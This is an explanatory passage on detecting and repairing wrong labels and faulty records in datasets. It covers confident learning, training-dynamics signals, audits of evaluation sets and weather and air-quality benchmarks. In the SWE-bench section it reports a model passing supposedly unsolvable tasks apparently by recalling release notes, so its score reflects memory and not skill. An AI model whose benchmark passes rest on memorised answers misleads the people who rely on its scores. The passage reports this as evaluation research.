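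Rounding may explain some of the similarity. For three pressures, the table lists the same average in both groups, but only as whole numbers. Two averages that both round to 5 can differ by almost 1, which is a whole standard error for one of these pressures. This is another reason to treat the result as grounds for requesting the original records rather than as proof. The journal later retracted the paper and others by the same authors.

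Carlisle's test applies only to groups formed at random. In an ordinary hospital table, patients with and without a stroke should differ in age and blood pressure, and there is no fixed size that difference should be.

### Records made by a program

All of these tests work best against someone who makes up numbers by hand or copies them carelessly, and a program can avoid both mistakes. Bradshaw and Payne (2021), in *Detecting fabrication in large-scale molecular omics data*, tested whether machine learning could find program-generated data in data from 100 tumour samples. The real data showed gains and losses in the number of copies of 17,156 genes for each tumour.

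They made fake samples in three ways. The simplest was to pick a random number for each gene between the lowest and highest real values. Another was to pick one of the real values separately for each gene. The most elaborate was to start with a real sample, erase a tenth of its values at a time and fill the gaps with a program's predictions, until none of the original values remained.

For each method, they trained five kinds of classifier on 50 real and 25 fake samples, then tested them on the same number of new ones. They repeated this 50 times with new fakes. A classifier that labeled every sample real would be right 67% of the time.

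| How the fakes were made | Best classifier's accuracy | Worst classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random numbers within the real range | 98% | 72% |
| Real values, reshuffled gene by gene | 74% | 58% |
| Predictions from other values | 100% | 66% |

Surprisingly, the most elaborate fakes were the easiest to detect. Four of the five classifiers identified them perfectly, even though they looked real in a plot and nearly preserved the correlation between two neighbouring genes. The reshuffled samples had lost that correlation, which should have made them easy to detect, but most classifiers did little better than labelling every sample real. Each sample had 17,156 values, and the 75 training samples were probably too few to show which relationships mattered.

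Bradshaw and Payne then replaced the gene values with 20 numbers, the frequencies of the digits 0 to 9 in the first and second decimal places. Accuracy rose to between 82% and 100% across the classifiers and types of fake. Digit frequencies varied less among the fake samples than among the real ones, a difference few people would notice by looking at a table.

These classifiers were trained on fakes made by the same method as those in the test. A dataset builder seldom has such examples, and a classifier trained on one program's fakes may miss another's. The experiment also used only one kind of data and predates current generative models, so its accuracy figures can't be applied to a table of patients generated by one of those models.

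Mo and colleagues argue that generative AI could now produce entire trials that avoid the traditional warning signs. Their argument is reasonable, though they don't measure a detection rate. A program fitted to real patient data can vary the rows, leave a realistic number of gaps and reproduce the correlations between columns. It can then calculate the averages from those rows, so they will pass GRIM.

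Such a program may do worse with details that connect the rows. In a real hospital, one nurse may round blood pressures to the nearest 10, a replacement monitor may shift all readings from the day it is installed, and appointments stop on public holidays. A generator that writes each row separately would not normally reproduce these patterns unless someone who knew about them added them. A builder can look for them by comparing the table with staff rotas, equipment logs and calendars, but only if the publisher has disclosed where and when the patients were seen.

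## Using trained models to find wrong labels

Anyone who can train a model on a dataset can use the model to check its labels. This is useful because few publishers disclose enough for a builder to compare a table with staff rotas and equipment logs. If the model has learned from thousands of examples and still can't predict the label of one of them, that label is suspect. For instance, a patient's "normal" label is worth checking if a hundred patients with similar symptoms and test results were recorded as short of oxygen.

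The model's only evidence is the other labels. The check therefore depends on most similar examples having correct ones.

### Confident learning

Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, turned this idea into a procedure that works with any model that predicts a probability for each class:

1. Split the data into parts, for example four. Train on three parts and predict the fourth, then repeat until every example has a prediction from a model that never saw its label. A model that had seen a wrong label might simply have memorised it.
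2. Set a threshold for each class. Take all the examples recorded as that class and average the probabilities that the model gives the class.
3. Find each example's likely label, which is the class whose threshold its probability reaches. If it reaches more than one, choose the most probable. If it reaches none, leave the example out of the count.
4. Count the examples for each combination of recorded and likely label, and scale the counts to match the number of examples recorded as each class. The combinations that disagree give an estimate of the label error rate.
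5. Rank the suspects by margin, which is the probability of the recorded label minus the highest probability of any other class. The lowest margin comes first.

Here are six invented patient records:

| Record | Recorded label | Predicted chance of low oxygen | Predicted chance of normal | Likely label | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low | 0.65 | 0.35 | Low | 0.30 |
| 2 | Low | 0.60 | 0.40 | Low | 0.20 |
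| 3 | Low | 0.10 | 0.90 | **Normal** | −0.80 |
| 4 | Normal | 0.04 | 0.96 | Normal | 0.92 |
| 5 | Normal | 0.08 | 0.92 | Normal | 0.84 |
| 6 | Normal | 0.48 | 0.52 | **Low** | 0.04 |

The threshold for "low" is the average of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.10, or 0.45. The threshold for "normal" is the average of 0.96, 0.92 and 0.52, or 0.80. The count table is then:

| | Likely low | Likely normal |
|---|---|---|
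| **Recorded as low** | 2 | 1 |
| **Recorded as normal** | 1 | 2 |

Two of the six labels look wrong, and a reviewer would start with record 3. Record 6 shows why each class needs its own threshold. The model gives "normal" a slightly higher probability for this patient, so a check that only compared the label with the most probable class would accept it. But the model usually gives normal patients a much higher probability of being normal, and 0.48 is a high probability for low oxygen.

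The method assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the true class. When Northcutt and colleagues changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 photograph labels to fit this assumption, the method found 86–88% of the wrong labels, but 30–33% of the labels it flagged were actually correct.

Real errors are harder to judge. People checked 500 flagged images from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and found a problem of some kind in 58% of them. Some of these problems came from the classes themselves. For example, a missile is a projectile, but the largest disagreement in the count table was 645 images labeled "projectile" that the method classified as "missile".

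Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, applied confident learning to ten well-known datasets and had five online workers review each flagged label, or only a sample of them in the two largest datasets. The share of false alarms averaged 49% but ranged from 10% for a set of audio clips to 85% for the MNIST digits, which have very few wrong labels.

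The ranking tends to be more reliable than the estimated error rate. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that in tests on CIFAR-10, a randomly chosen wrong label ranked as more suspicious than a randomly chosen correct one at least 96.7% of the time. But on a similar collection with 100 classes, confident learning estimated an error rate of 34.7% when 41.3% of the labels were wrong.

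### Watching a model learn

Other methods need only one model because they record how it responds to each example during training. Neural networks usually learn patterns that many examples share before they memorise the exceptions, so a wrong label tends to have a high loss for longer than a correct one. With cross-entropy, the loss is −log(*p*), where *p* is the probability that the model gives the recorded label. Suppose *p* changes like this over five epochs, or passes through the data:

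| | Epoch 1 | Epoch 2 | Epoch 3 | Epoch 4 | Epoch 5 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.22 |
| Wrong label | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 1.35 |

By the fifth epoch the model has memorised the wrong label and the two losses are identical, but their averages over all the epochs still differ.

The builder also has to choose a cutoff for suspicious scores. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) describes a method called area under the margin, which averages each example's margin over training. To set the cutoff, the method assigns some examples to a made-up class, so their labels are certainly wrong, and takes the 99th percentile of their average margins. Other examples with average margins below this cutoff are suspect.

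Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, compared many ways of finding wrong labels in images and tables. No method was best in every test, but the most reliable one averaged the model's probabilities over all epochs and calculated the margin from those averages. Holding examples out of training didn't consistently help, except with confident learning. Each method was set to flag as many examples as there were wrong labels, a number that a builder wouldn't normally know.

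### Errors in heart outlines

Another approach checks whether the model settles on an answer. A gradient is a list of numbers that describes how sensitive the model's response is to small changes in an example. If the example's label conflicts with the labels of similar examples, training may keep shifting the model's response back and forth, so the gradient keeps changing. The variance-of-gradients method measures how much each number varies over the last few epochs and averages the results.

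Islam and colleagues compared this method with high loss in their heart-ultrasound study, after planting random errors in 25% of the outlines used for training and validation:

| Planted error | Wrong outlines flagged, by gradient variance | Wrong outlines flagged, by loss | Correct outlines left unflagged, by gradient variance | Correct outlines left unflagged, by loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of a structure missing | 86% | 32% | 91% | 97% |
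| Boundary moved | 97% | 87% | 99% | 97% |
| Two structures merged | 100% | 100% | 99% | 87% |

Gradient variance did much better on incomplete outlines, perhaps because a small missing piece hardly raises the loss for the whole image. But the gap between 86% and 32% is also partly due to where the limit for flagging fell. Both methods flagged scores that were unusually high compared with the rest, and for incomplete outlines this rule produced fewer false alarms with loss. A lower limit for loss would have found more of the errors but raised more false alarms.

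As with the dishonest clinics, the rarer the errors, the larger the share of flags that are false alarms. With 25% of the outlines incomplete, about 24% of the flags from gradient variance would be false alarms. Islam and colleagues note that annotation errors typically affect less than 10% of real data. At 10%, with the same detection rates, almost half the flags would be false alarms.

### Planted errors and real ones

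In *Learning to Detect Label Errors by Making Them*, Penquitt, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) planted label errors both to train a detector and to test it. They deleted the labels of some objects, changed the class of others and added labels for objects that weren't there. They then trained a neural network to find these changes by comparing the altered labels with the original image and another model's predictions.

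They tested it on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes whose labels assign each part of an image to a class such as "road" or "person":

| | Planted errors | Real errors |
|---|---|---|
| Known errors | 3,106 | 459 |
| Errors found | 2,975 (96%) | 323 (70%) |
| False alarms | 4,423 | 4,568 |
| False-alarm share | 60% | 93% |

The number of false alarms hardly changed, but they made up a larger share of the network's flags, mainly because the known real errors were much rarer than the planted ones. Even if the network had found 96% of the known real errors, about 91% of its flags would have been false alarms.

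The 70% figure is probably too high. People compiled the list of real errors by reviewing suspects from this network and one earlier method, so the list leaves out any error that both missed. Some of the false alarms may also be real errors that nobody has confirmed yet.

The share of flags that were real errors also varied between datasets. Penquitt and colleagues ran the detector with a stricter limit on 200 images from each of four other datasets. In COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, 35 of 85 flags were real errors, but in ADE20K, which has 150 classes, only 21 of 377 were.

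A better way to measure missed errors is to label the images again from scratch. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2025) did this for pedestrians in 1,497 images from KITTI, a driving dataset. The original labels had boxes for 896 pedestrians. Leaving out very small and doubtful figures, the researchers found another 206 pedestrians with no box or a badly placed one, over 18% of the combined total.

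They also tested how many of these errors existing methods could find. Under slightly looser rules, there were 330 missing or badly placed boxes. The methods look for pedestrians that an object detector sees but the labels omit, so they can't find anyone the detector also overlooks. One detector could reveal at most 186 of these errors and another at most 260. When the rules also counted smaller figures, up to 66% of the errors went undetected. Distant pedestrians are easy for both annotators and models to miss.

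### Faults that a model learns

A regular fault is even harder to find because the model learns it from the labels. Suppose, as before, that an oximeter misses low oxygen in 80 of 100 similar dark-skinned patients. The model learns to give each of them an 80% chance of being normal. The 80 wrong labels then have a margin of +0.6 and appear correct, while the 20 correct ones have a margin of −0.6 and are ranked as the most suspect. Deleting the suspected labels would remove every correct label in the group.

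Holding patients out of training doesn't prevent this, since the remaining patients' data contain the same fault. A more powerful model may make it worse. Northcutt and colleagues studied ten datasets and found that larger models reproduced systematic label errors more than smaller ones did.

RVL-CDIP, a set of 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies, shows how many errors a model can reproduce. Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, estimate that about 10.5% of its labels are wrong, yet the best published model agrees with 98.8% of the labels in the test set. If the test set has the same error rate, about 105 of every 1,000 labels are wrong, but the model disagrees with only 12. A builder who reviewed every disagreement would therefore find at most about 11% of the errors.

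Part of the reason may be that 35% of the test documents have a copy or near-copy in the training data, and that copy could carry the same wrong label. The error rate also depends on category definitions that Larson and Leach wrote because the original release had none. But even if only 5% of the labels were wrong, the model would reproduce at least three-quarters of the errors.

A model can also flag a correct label as wrong because the example is rare. One false alarm in the ten datasets was a photograph labelled "airplane", taken from inside the cockpit, looking out over the runway. Few other airplane photographs look like that, so the model predicted a different label. A model could flag the heavy rain from Hurricane Fern for the same reason.

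A model trained on other data can help find wrong labels without having learned the dataset's faults. *Sanitizing Manufacturing Dataset Labels Using Vision-Language Models* (Mahjourian and Nguyen, 2025) uses CLIP, a model trained on images and text from the internet, to score how well each label matches its photograph. CLIP hasn't learned the mistakes of the dataset's own annotators, but some of the labels also came from the web, so it may have learned the same mistakes that appear in those. Because CLIP was trained on images and text, it would also be little help with a table of temperatures.

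### Holding out a whole source

If the data comes from several sources, a builder can train a model on all but one and predict the labels of the held-out source. The model can't learn a fault that occurs only in that source. The builder then averages the source's residuals (recorded labels minus predictions) and repeats the process for each of the others.

Suppose five weather stations, A to E, each supply the same number of readings. Station E reads 1 °C high and the others are correct. A model predicts temperature from the date, altitude, air pressure and cloud cover, and we assume that these inputs predict the true temperature equally well at every station. If we train the model on A to D, E's readings are on average 1 °C above the predictions. If we train it on B to E, one of the four training stations reads 1 °C high, so the predictions are on average 0.25 °C too high and A seems to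 read 0.25 °C low.

| Station | True error (°C) | Average residual with random readings held out (°C) | Average residual with the whole station held out (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C and D | 0 | 0 | −0.25 each |
| E | +1.00 | 0 | +1.00 |

The middle column shows why holding out readings at random isn't enough. If every station has a different altitude, a model trained on some of E's readings can learn to add 1 °C at E's altitude, and its predictions for E's other readings will include the same error.

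A fault shared by several sources is harder to detect. If D and E both read 1 °C high, each has an average residual of only +0.75 °C when held out alone, because the other is still in the training data. Holding out both together gives the full +1.00 °C. It therefore makes sense to hold out together any sources that could share a fault, such as those that use the same model of thermometer or are maintained by the same company.

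For yes-or-no labels, the residual is the label (1 or 0) minus the predicted probability. An average residual near zero doesn't prove that a source's labels are correct. If half of a clinic's patients are ill and the clinic always enters the opposite answer, it still records half of them as ill, so the residuals can average zero even though every label is wrong. The builder should also check how often the predictions match the clinic's labels. If a thermometer has the wrong gain, comparing residuals on hot and cold days would reveal an error that might not show up in the overall average.

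The method fails completely when all the sources share a fault, because every average residual is then zero.

It also can't show which source is right, because the residuals would be the same if station E were correct and the other four stations each read 1 °C low.

E might also differ because it stands in a city centre that really is 1 °C warmer than the model predicts from its altitude and weather. Similarly, the most unusual centre in the stroke trial had older and sicker patients. Adding the amount of nearby paving to the inputs might explain the difference, but if E is the only city station, the model can't learn that effect from the other four. Someone would then have to put a calibrated thermometer beside E's and compare the readings.

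## Auditing an evaluation set

An audit checks some of the labels against better evidence than the record itself. Putting a calibrated thermometer beside station E's is a small audit. Audits are particularly worthwhile for evaluation data because a few wrong labels can change which model looks best, and a test set often has only a few thousand labels, so people can check a useful share of them by hand.

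### How to run an audit

1. Choose the better evidence. For an oximeter reading it could be an arterial blood test, and for a typed number, a scan of the original form. If nothing better than the record exists, triple collocation and similar methods are the fallback.
2. Draw a random sample of labels from each source.
3. Check the sample without seeing any model's answers. A checker who knows that a good model disagrees with a label will look harder for a reason to reject it. It also helps to hide the recorded label until the checker has written down an answer.
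4. Estimate the label error rate *e*, with an interval.
5. Correct the score, or score the model again on the checked labels.

Even the better evidence used to check labels contains mistakes, and these matter most when few of the labels are wrong. Suppose 1% of yes-or-no labels are wrong and the checkers are independently wrong 2% of the time. The checkers will disagree with about 3% of the labels, but about two-thirds of those disagreements will be their own mistakes. Someone else should therefore review each disputed label.

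Sampling each source separately helps to find a bad source that supplies few labels. Take an evaluation set with 9,000 labels from a hospital and 1,000 from a clinic. A plain random sample of 300 would include only about 30 from the clinic. Suppose the auditor instead draws 150 from each and finds 3 wrong labels from the hospital (2%) and 45 from the clinic (30%). The overall rate weights each source by its share of the dataset:

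*e* = 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 30% = 4.8%

Dividing all 48 errors by 300 would give 16%, which is far too high because the clinic supplied half the sample but only a tenth of the dataset.

### How many labels to check

If a share *e* of the labels is wrong, the chance that *n* random labels are all correct is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For *e* = 1% and *n* = 300, that is about 5%. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 random labels can therefore say with 95% confidence that *e* is below about 1%. For other sample sizes with no errors, the 95% upper limit on *e* is roughly 3/*n*.

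This limit applies to the dataset as a whole. If the 300 labels come from ten sources, 30 from each, finding no errors only limits each source's error rate to below about 10%. The sample should also be spread across the whole record, because many faults affect many readings in a row. Three hundred successive readings from one afternoon are unlikely to reveal that a sensor stuck for a week in March.

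When the auditor finds errors, the confidence interval for the error rate is wider than people tend to expect. If 30 of 300 labels are wrong, the estimate is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 7% to 14%.

### Correcting the score

For two classes and label errors that are independent of the model's mistakes, the earlier accuracy formula can be solved for the true accuracy:

*A* = (*A*′ − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*)

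Model P, from the hospital example, scored 83.6% on a test where 10% of the labels were wrong. The formula gives (0.836 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 92%, which is P's true accuracy. If the 10% estimate came from 300 checked labels, the interval for *e* means P's true accuracy could be from about 89% to 97%.

The formula fails for model Q, which repeats the oximeters' mistakes: its score of 92.7% becomes an impossible 103%.

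It is safer to compare the model's answers directly with the checked labels. On 300 checked items, P would get about 92% right, with an interval of roughly 88% to 95%, and Q would get about 85%. This method requires no assumption about independence, and in this example it also gives a slightly narrower interval for P. The formula is mainly useful when a score is published without the model's individual answers.

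### Checking only the model's "mistakes"

Developers often save time by checking only the examples where a model disagrees with the label. If 5% of 1,000 labels are wrong, and a model has a true accuracy of 90% with mistakes independent of the label errors, it will disagree with 95 of the 950 correct labels and 45 of the 50 wrong ones. Developers who check these 140 disagreements will find that 32% of the labels they check are wrong, more than six times the 5% rate in the full set.

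Correcting the 45 labels raises the score from 86% to 90.5%. That is slightly too high, because the model gave the same wrong answer as the other five bad labels and nobody checked them. Here is the same repair for P and Q:

| | Example above | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among 1,000 | 50 | 100 | 100 |
| Labels the model disagrees with | 140 | 164 | 73 |
| Wrong labels among those | 45 (32%) | 92 (56%) | 10 (14%) |
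| Score before repair | 86.0% | 83.6% | 92.7% |
| Score after repair | 90.5% | 92.8% | 93.7% |
| **True accuracy** | **90.0%** | **92.0%** | **84.7%** |

This kind of repair can only raise a score. It does little harm when errors are independent, but it leaves Q's score 9 points too high and still ahead of P's.

One remedy is to use both models' disagreements with the labels to correct a single set, then score both models on that set. P disagrees with 92 of the 100 wrong labels, so Q loses credit for nearly all the mistakes it shares with the oximeters. Q's score falls to about 85%, while P's stays near 92%. This works only because P was trained on blood tests, since two models trained on oximeter records would leave most of the errors uncorrected.

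An audit is more reliable if it also checks a random sample of the labels that match the model's answers. Q's answers match 927 labels, of which 90 are wrong, so a sample of 100 of these would contain about ten errors.

### The audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified tests programming ability with 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model gets a description of a real fault and the code as it was before anyone fixed it. The model writes a fix, and the answer key is a set of automatic tests, hidden from the model, that the fix must pass.

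OpenAI published the benchmark in 2024 after software engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an older version, three engineers to a problem, to weed out the faulty ones. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a second audit, of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

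| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests demand a particular way of writing the fix | 35.5% |
| Tests check for features the description doesn't mention | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but the description doesn't give that name, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails. In another, the original programmers fixed three faults at once, so the tests cover all three, but the description mentions only one.

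These are design faults in an answer key, not fraud. The tests came with the original fixes, and the people who wrote the tests had no reason to allow for every other solution.

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and tests that reject correct answers would be concentrated among these, so the 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems are sound, the faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of all 500. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by a research organisation that runs its own evaluations, gives an earlier estimate of 5–10% for the whole set, which Epoch AI called "relatively low". The two organisations may define a serious fault differently, but OpenAI's count alone exceeds that range. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

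A random sample of the other 362 would have narrowed this down. If the engineers had checked 100 of them and found no faults, the fault rate for the whole benchmark would probably be between 16% and 19%.

The audit also could not find tests that let wrong answers through, except by luck, because most of those tests would belong to problems that o3 passed. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, asked four of the projects' current maintainers whether they would merge fixes that the tests had accepted, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them. The maintainers covered three of the 12 projects and 95 of the 500 problems. They could also reject working code for being badly written, so a rejection doesn't prove that the tests were wrong.

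An error rate alone isn't enough to correct the scores, because some passes reflect memory rather than skill. The best published score at the time of OpenAI's audit was 80.9%. If 82 problems were impossible, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, and the best model would have solved nearly 97% of the sound problems. But OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter that the tests required and the description left out, apparently remembered from the software's release notes.

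OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro. In a later audit, OpenAI judged about 30% of the replacement's tasks to be broken. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of those public tasks are broken, the best model must pass at least a third of the broken ones, so some broken tasks are still possible to pass.

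### Weather stations or a reconstruction of the weather

The programming audit had an agreed standard, since engineers can usually tell whether a fix works. People evaluating weather forecasts have to choose between two imperfect references, reanalysis data and station measurements. Most AI weather models are trained on a reanalysis called ERA5 and scored against it. ERA5 uses a weather model to combine past observations into values for a complete global grid, but each value describes an area roughly 30 km across. A station measures the air in one place, and its readings can have the faults described earlier.

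*WeatherReal* (Jin, Weyn and colleagues, 2024) collected station readings for 2023 so that developers could score forecasts against measurements. On 26 July the station on the Greek island of Skyros reached 44.0 °C, while ERA5 had a high of 31.6 °C there. The station's reading had jumped 11 °C in a day, which would normally be a reason to suspect the instrument. But reports from users of Microsoft's weather service also suggested that ERA5 was too cool across much of south-eastern Europe that day. The sea around the islands probably explains much of the gap, because it keeps a grid cell's average temperature below that of the land.

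Many of the benchmark's quality checks resemble those of GHCN-Daily. Before comparing neighbouring stations, Jin and colleagues merge records that appear to come from one station under several identification numbers. Otherwise, a faulty station's readings could pass the comparison because they match the same station's readings under another number.

Jin and colleagues also compare stations with ERA5, which helps when most of a station's record is wrong. At one station, only 15% of the year's pressure readings were normal, so a check against the station's own typical values would have rejected the good readings. Comparison with ERA5 correctly identified which readings were good. But at Zhanjiang in China, the same kind of comparison wrongly flagged a real reading of about 975 hPa while a typhoon was coming ashore, because the ERA5 value was 10 hPa too high. Jin and colleagues added a rule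 that restores such readings if the pressure falls and rises steadily around them.

Aurora, an AI model, beat the European weather centre's conventional forecast by about as much when checked against weather stations as it had in earlier tests. Jin and colleagues conclude that overall accuracy is "not very sensitive" to the choice of observations. But in the heatwave region in July 2023, Aurora's advantage in afternoon temperatures almost disappeared for forecasts up to two days ahead.

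The top result in the temperature ranking calls for more caution. MS-Point, Microsoft's own forecast, had a typical error of 2.26 °C, compared with 2.42 °C for Aurora. Microsoft also built the benchmark, and MS-Point learns from station observations. Some of its lead probably comes from learning real local weather patterns, but it could also have learned that a particular thermometer reads too warm, which would lower its measured error.

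### How the reference changes a ranking

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *RealBench*, scored AI models on weather from 2025 against ERA5, more than 10,000 stations and an operational analysis. The last of these is the European centre's near-real-time estimate of the weather, made without the later observations that go into ERA5. These are the typical temperature errors in °C:

| Model | Day 1, analysis | Day 1, stations | Day 10, analysis | Day 10, stations |
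|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIFS | 0.90 | 2.28 | 2.58 | 4.16 |
| FengWu | 0.84 | 2.29 | 2.40 | 3.90 |
| FuXi | 0.87 | 2.29 | 2.31 | 3.90 |
| GraphCast | 0.89 | 2.33 | 2.72 | 4.28 |
| Aurora | 0.84 | 2.35 | 2.49 | 4.03 |
| Pangu-Weather | 1.03 | 2.46 | 3.28 | 4.74 |
| Stormer | 1.26 | 2.67 | 2.69 | 4.25 |

For one-day forecasts, AIFS moves from fifth place to first when station observations replace the analysis as ground truth, and Aurora drops from joint first to fifth. For ten-day forecasts, the order stays the same apart from a tie at the top.

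This happens largely because ERA5 itself differs from the stations by 2.14 °C on average. Adding independent errors of that size to forecasts with errors of 0.84 and 0.90 °C gives totals of 2.30 and 2.32 °C. The difference between the models shrinks from 0.06 to 0.02 °C, and small local effects can reverse it. By day 10 the models differ by much more, and the ranking is the same against both references. A lead of 0.01 °C on day 1 is therefore a poor reason to choose AIFS.

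A fair comparison of two references would use the same places for both. Li and colleagues present the larger errors against stations as a sign of how hard real conditions are. Temperature errors are larger against stations, but for east–west wind ten days ahead, AIFS has an error of 3.17 m/s against stations and 4.23 m/s against the analysis. This is probably because the analysis covers the oceans, where winds are strong, while most stations are on land.

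The benchmark's quality check is also weak. It divides each station reading by the ERA5 value and flags the reading if the ratio exceeds a limit. For temperatures in Celsius the limit is 6, so the check flags a plausible reading of 7 °C when ERA5 gives 1 °C, but accepts anything up to 120 °C, including every reading below zero, when ERA5 gives 20 °C. The published limit for sea-level pressure is 9,000, which no reading could reach, so it may be a misprint.

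Li and colleagues then replace each flagged reading with the ERA5 value. Those labels no longer come from a station, and they favour models trained on ERA5. If the check flags few readings, this hardly affects the averages, but dropping the flagged readings would have avoided the problem.

Guk (2026), in *GraphCast faithfully reproduces ERA5 near-surface wind speed at Antarctic stations*, found that GraphCast's wind forecasts at four Antarctic stations were close to ERA5, but ERA5 was far from the measured winds. At three of the four stations, GraphCast was even further from the measurements than ERA5 was. The forecasts therefore look accurate when compared with ERA5 and inaccurate when compared with the measurements. Guk calls the results preliminary and the sample too small for strong conclusions. The results are what one would expect from a model that learned ERA5's errors along with the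 weather.

### Gaps and units in air-quality data

Air-quality benchmarks have often filled gaps in their records by interpolating linearly between the readings on either side. When evaluation data includes these filled values, a model's score rises for matching the interpolation, even if the actual pollution was different. *AirQualityBench* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) leaves the gaps unfilled and scores forecasts only where a monitor supplied a valid reading. It has hourly data on six pollutants from 3,720 stations between 2021 and 2025, taken from OpenAQ, a platform that collects measurements from many networks.

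AirQualityBench keeps a station if it has valid readings for more than half of the period for at least one pollutant, which retains about 35% of the candidates. *Air Quality Arena* (2026), which describes a rival benchmark, reports that OpenAQ data failed its continuity requirements at almost every station it assessed. A stricter rule would give more complete records but remove many stations in places with few monitors. In AirQualityBench, the average share of missing readings is 31% in Europe and 61% in Africa.

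Xu and colleagues describe only basic quality control, which removes missing-data codes, negative readings and implausible outliers. These checks would not catch drift, or a monitor with cotton in its air inlet. Removing negative readings can also turn random error into systematic error. If the air is perfectly clean and a monitor's random error has a standard deviation of 2 micrograms per cubic metre, about half its readings will be negative. Without them, the average reading is 1.6 instead of zero.

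A larger problem is that the benchmark keeps each provider's units, and Xu and colleagues warn that the units for carbon monoxide may differ between sources. One part per million of the gas is roughly 1,150 micrograms per cubic metre, so the same air could be labelled 1 at one station and 1,150 at another. An average error over such stations has no clear physical meaning.

The ranking of the models depends on how error is measured. Among 12 models forecasting 12 hours ahead, STTN has the lowest overall average error, 6.56, just ahead of D2STGNN at 6.62. But D2STGNN is better for four of the six pollutants. STTN is better only for sulphur dioxide and carbon monoxide, and the carbon monoxide errors are so much larger than the others that they probably determine which of the two has the lower average. A third model, PDFormer, has the lowest average percentage error.

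Xu and colleagues also claim that good results on cleaned-up datasets don't reliably carry over to fragmented ones. That is plausible, but they didn't test it by running the same models on a gap-filled version. They did show that giving a model the locations of the gaps helps, since D2STGNN's error rose from 6.62 to 7.45 without that information.

The published results need checking too. One table ranks D2STGNN first for carbon monoxide at 12 hours, but in another its error is 48.48, higher than STTN's 45.54. Anyone choosing a model for that gas should convert the labels to a single unit and then use the errors rather than the ranking.

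## Repairing the data and preventing a repeat

Converting carbon monoxide labels to a single unit is an easy repair, because anyone who knows the units can calculate the right value from the wrong one. Many faults destroy the information needed for this, so the best repair depends on what went wrong:

| What went wrong | Repair to try first |
|---|---|
| An offset of known size | Subtract it |
| Drift, with a calibration before and after | Subtract an offset that grows with time |
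| A clock that ran an hour fast | Shift the times |
| Missing values stored as −999 | Mark them as missing |
| A saturated sensor | Record "at least this much" |
| A noisy but unbiased source | Give it less weight |
| A clerk who misses a known share of cases | Train with an error table |
| A stuck sensor or invented records | Measure again, or drop them |

However the builder repairs a value, they should keep the original and put the new one in a separate column with the reason for the change, because later evidence may show that the repair was wrong.

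### Measuring again or correcting an offset

Measuring again is the best repair because it doesn't depend on a theory about the fault, but it works only if the thing measured still exists. A hospital can have a stored scan reread, but nobody can measure last April's air again. The next best option is to go back to an earlier step in the record, such as the minute readings behind a suspicious daily high. If money is short, evaluation labels should be repaired first, as with audits.

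Correcting an offset requires knowing its size. The usual way to find it is to run the faulty instrument beside a sound one and average the differences between their readings.

The correction also assumes that the offset was constant. Suppose a thermometer reads 1.5 °C high on sunny afternoons and correctly before sunrise, much as the HO-83 did at Tucson. Subtracting the average error of 0.75 °C leaves every daily high 0.75 °C too warm and makes every daily low 0.75 °C too cold.

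Correcting drift requires a similar assumption about how the error developed. Suppose a thermometer was correct in one January and 1.2 °C too high the next. Subtracting an offset that grows by 0.1 °C a month works if the error grew steadily. If instead someone knocked the sensor in July and the whole error appeared at once, the corrected readings will be up to 0.6 °C too low before the knock and up to 0.6 °C too high after it. Comparing the station with its neighbours may show which happened.

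### Giving a source less weight

If a source is noisy but unbiased, its readings still contain information. For example, if two thermometers in the same place have independent random errors of 0.5 and 1.0 °C, their plain average has an error of 0.56 °C, which is worse than the better thermometer alone. Weighting each reading by one over its error variance gives the better thermometer 80% of the weight and reduces the error to 0.45 °C. The equivalent in training is to multiply each example's loss by the weight of its source.

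Weighting is a poor repair for systematic error. A source that reads 1 °C high still adds 0.2 °C to the average when it has 20% of the weight.

### How dropping data can add bias

Dropping bad labels doesn't require knowing the true values, so it is the usual choice for invented records. The managers of the ESPS2 stroke trial excluded the data from a fraudulent centre, and the results hardly changed. But dropping labels can do more harm than the fault itself if the fault is more common in some conditions than in others.

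Suppose the true daily high is 25 °C on 80 days of a summer and 35 °C on the other 20. The thermometer's fan fails on ten of the hot days, and those days' readings are 2 °C too high.

| What the builder does | Average high |
|---|---|
| (True value) | 27.0 °C |
| Keeps all the readings | 27.2 °C |
| Drops the ten bad days | 26.1 °C |
| Drops them and counts each remaining hot day twice | 27.0 °C |

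Dropping the days with faulty readings replaces an error of 0.2 °C with one of 0.9 °C in the opposite direction. Counting the remaining hot days twice corrects the average only if they resemble the missing ones, so no reweighting could make up for the missing days if the fan always failed on the very hottest ones.

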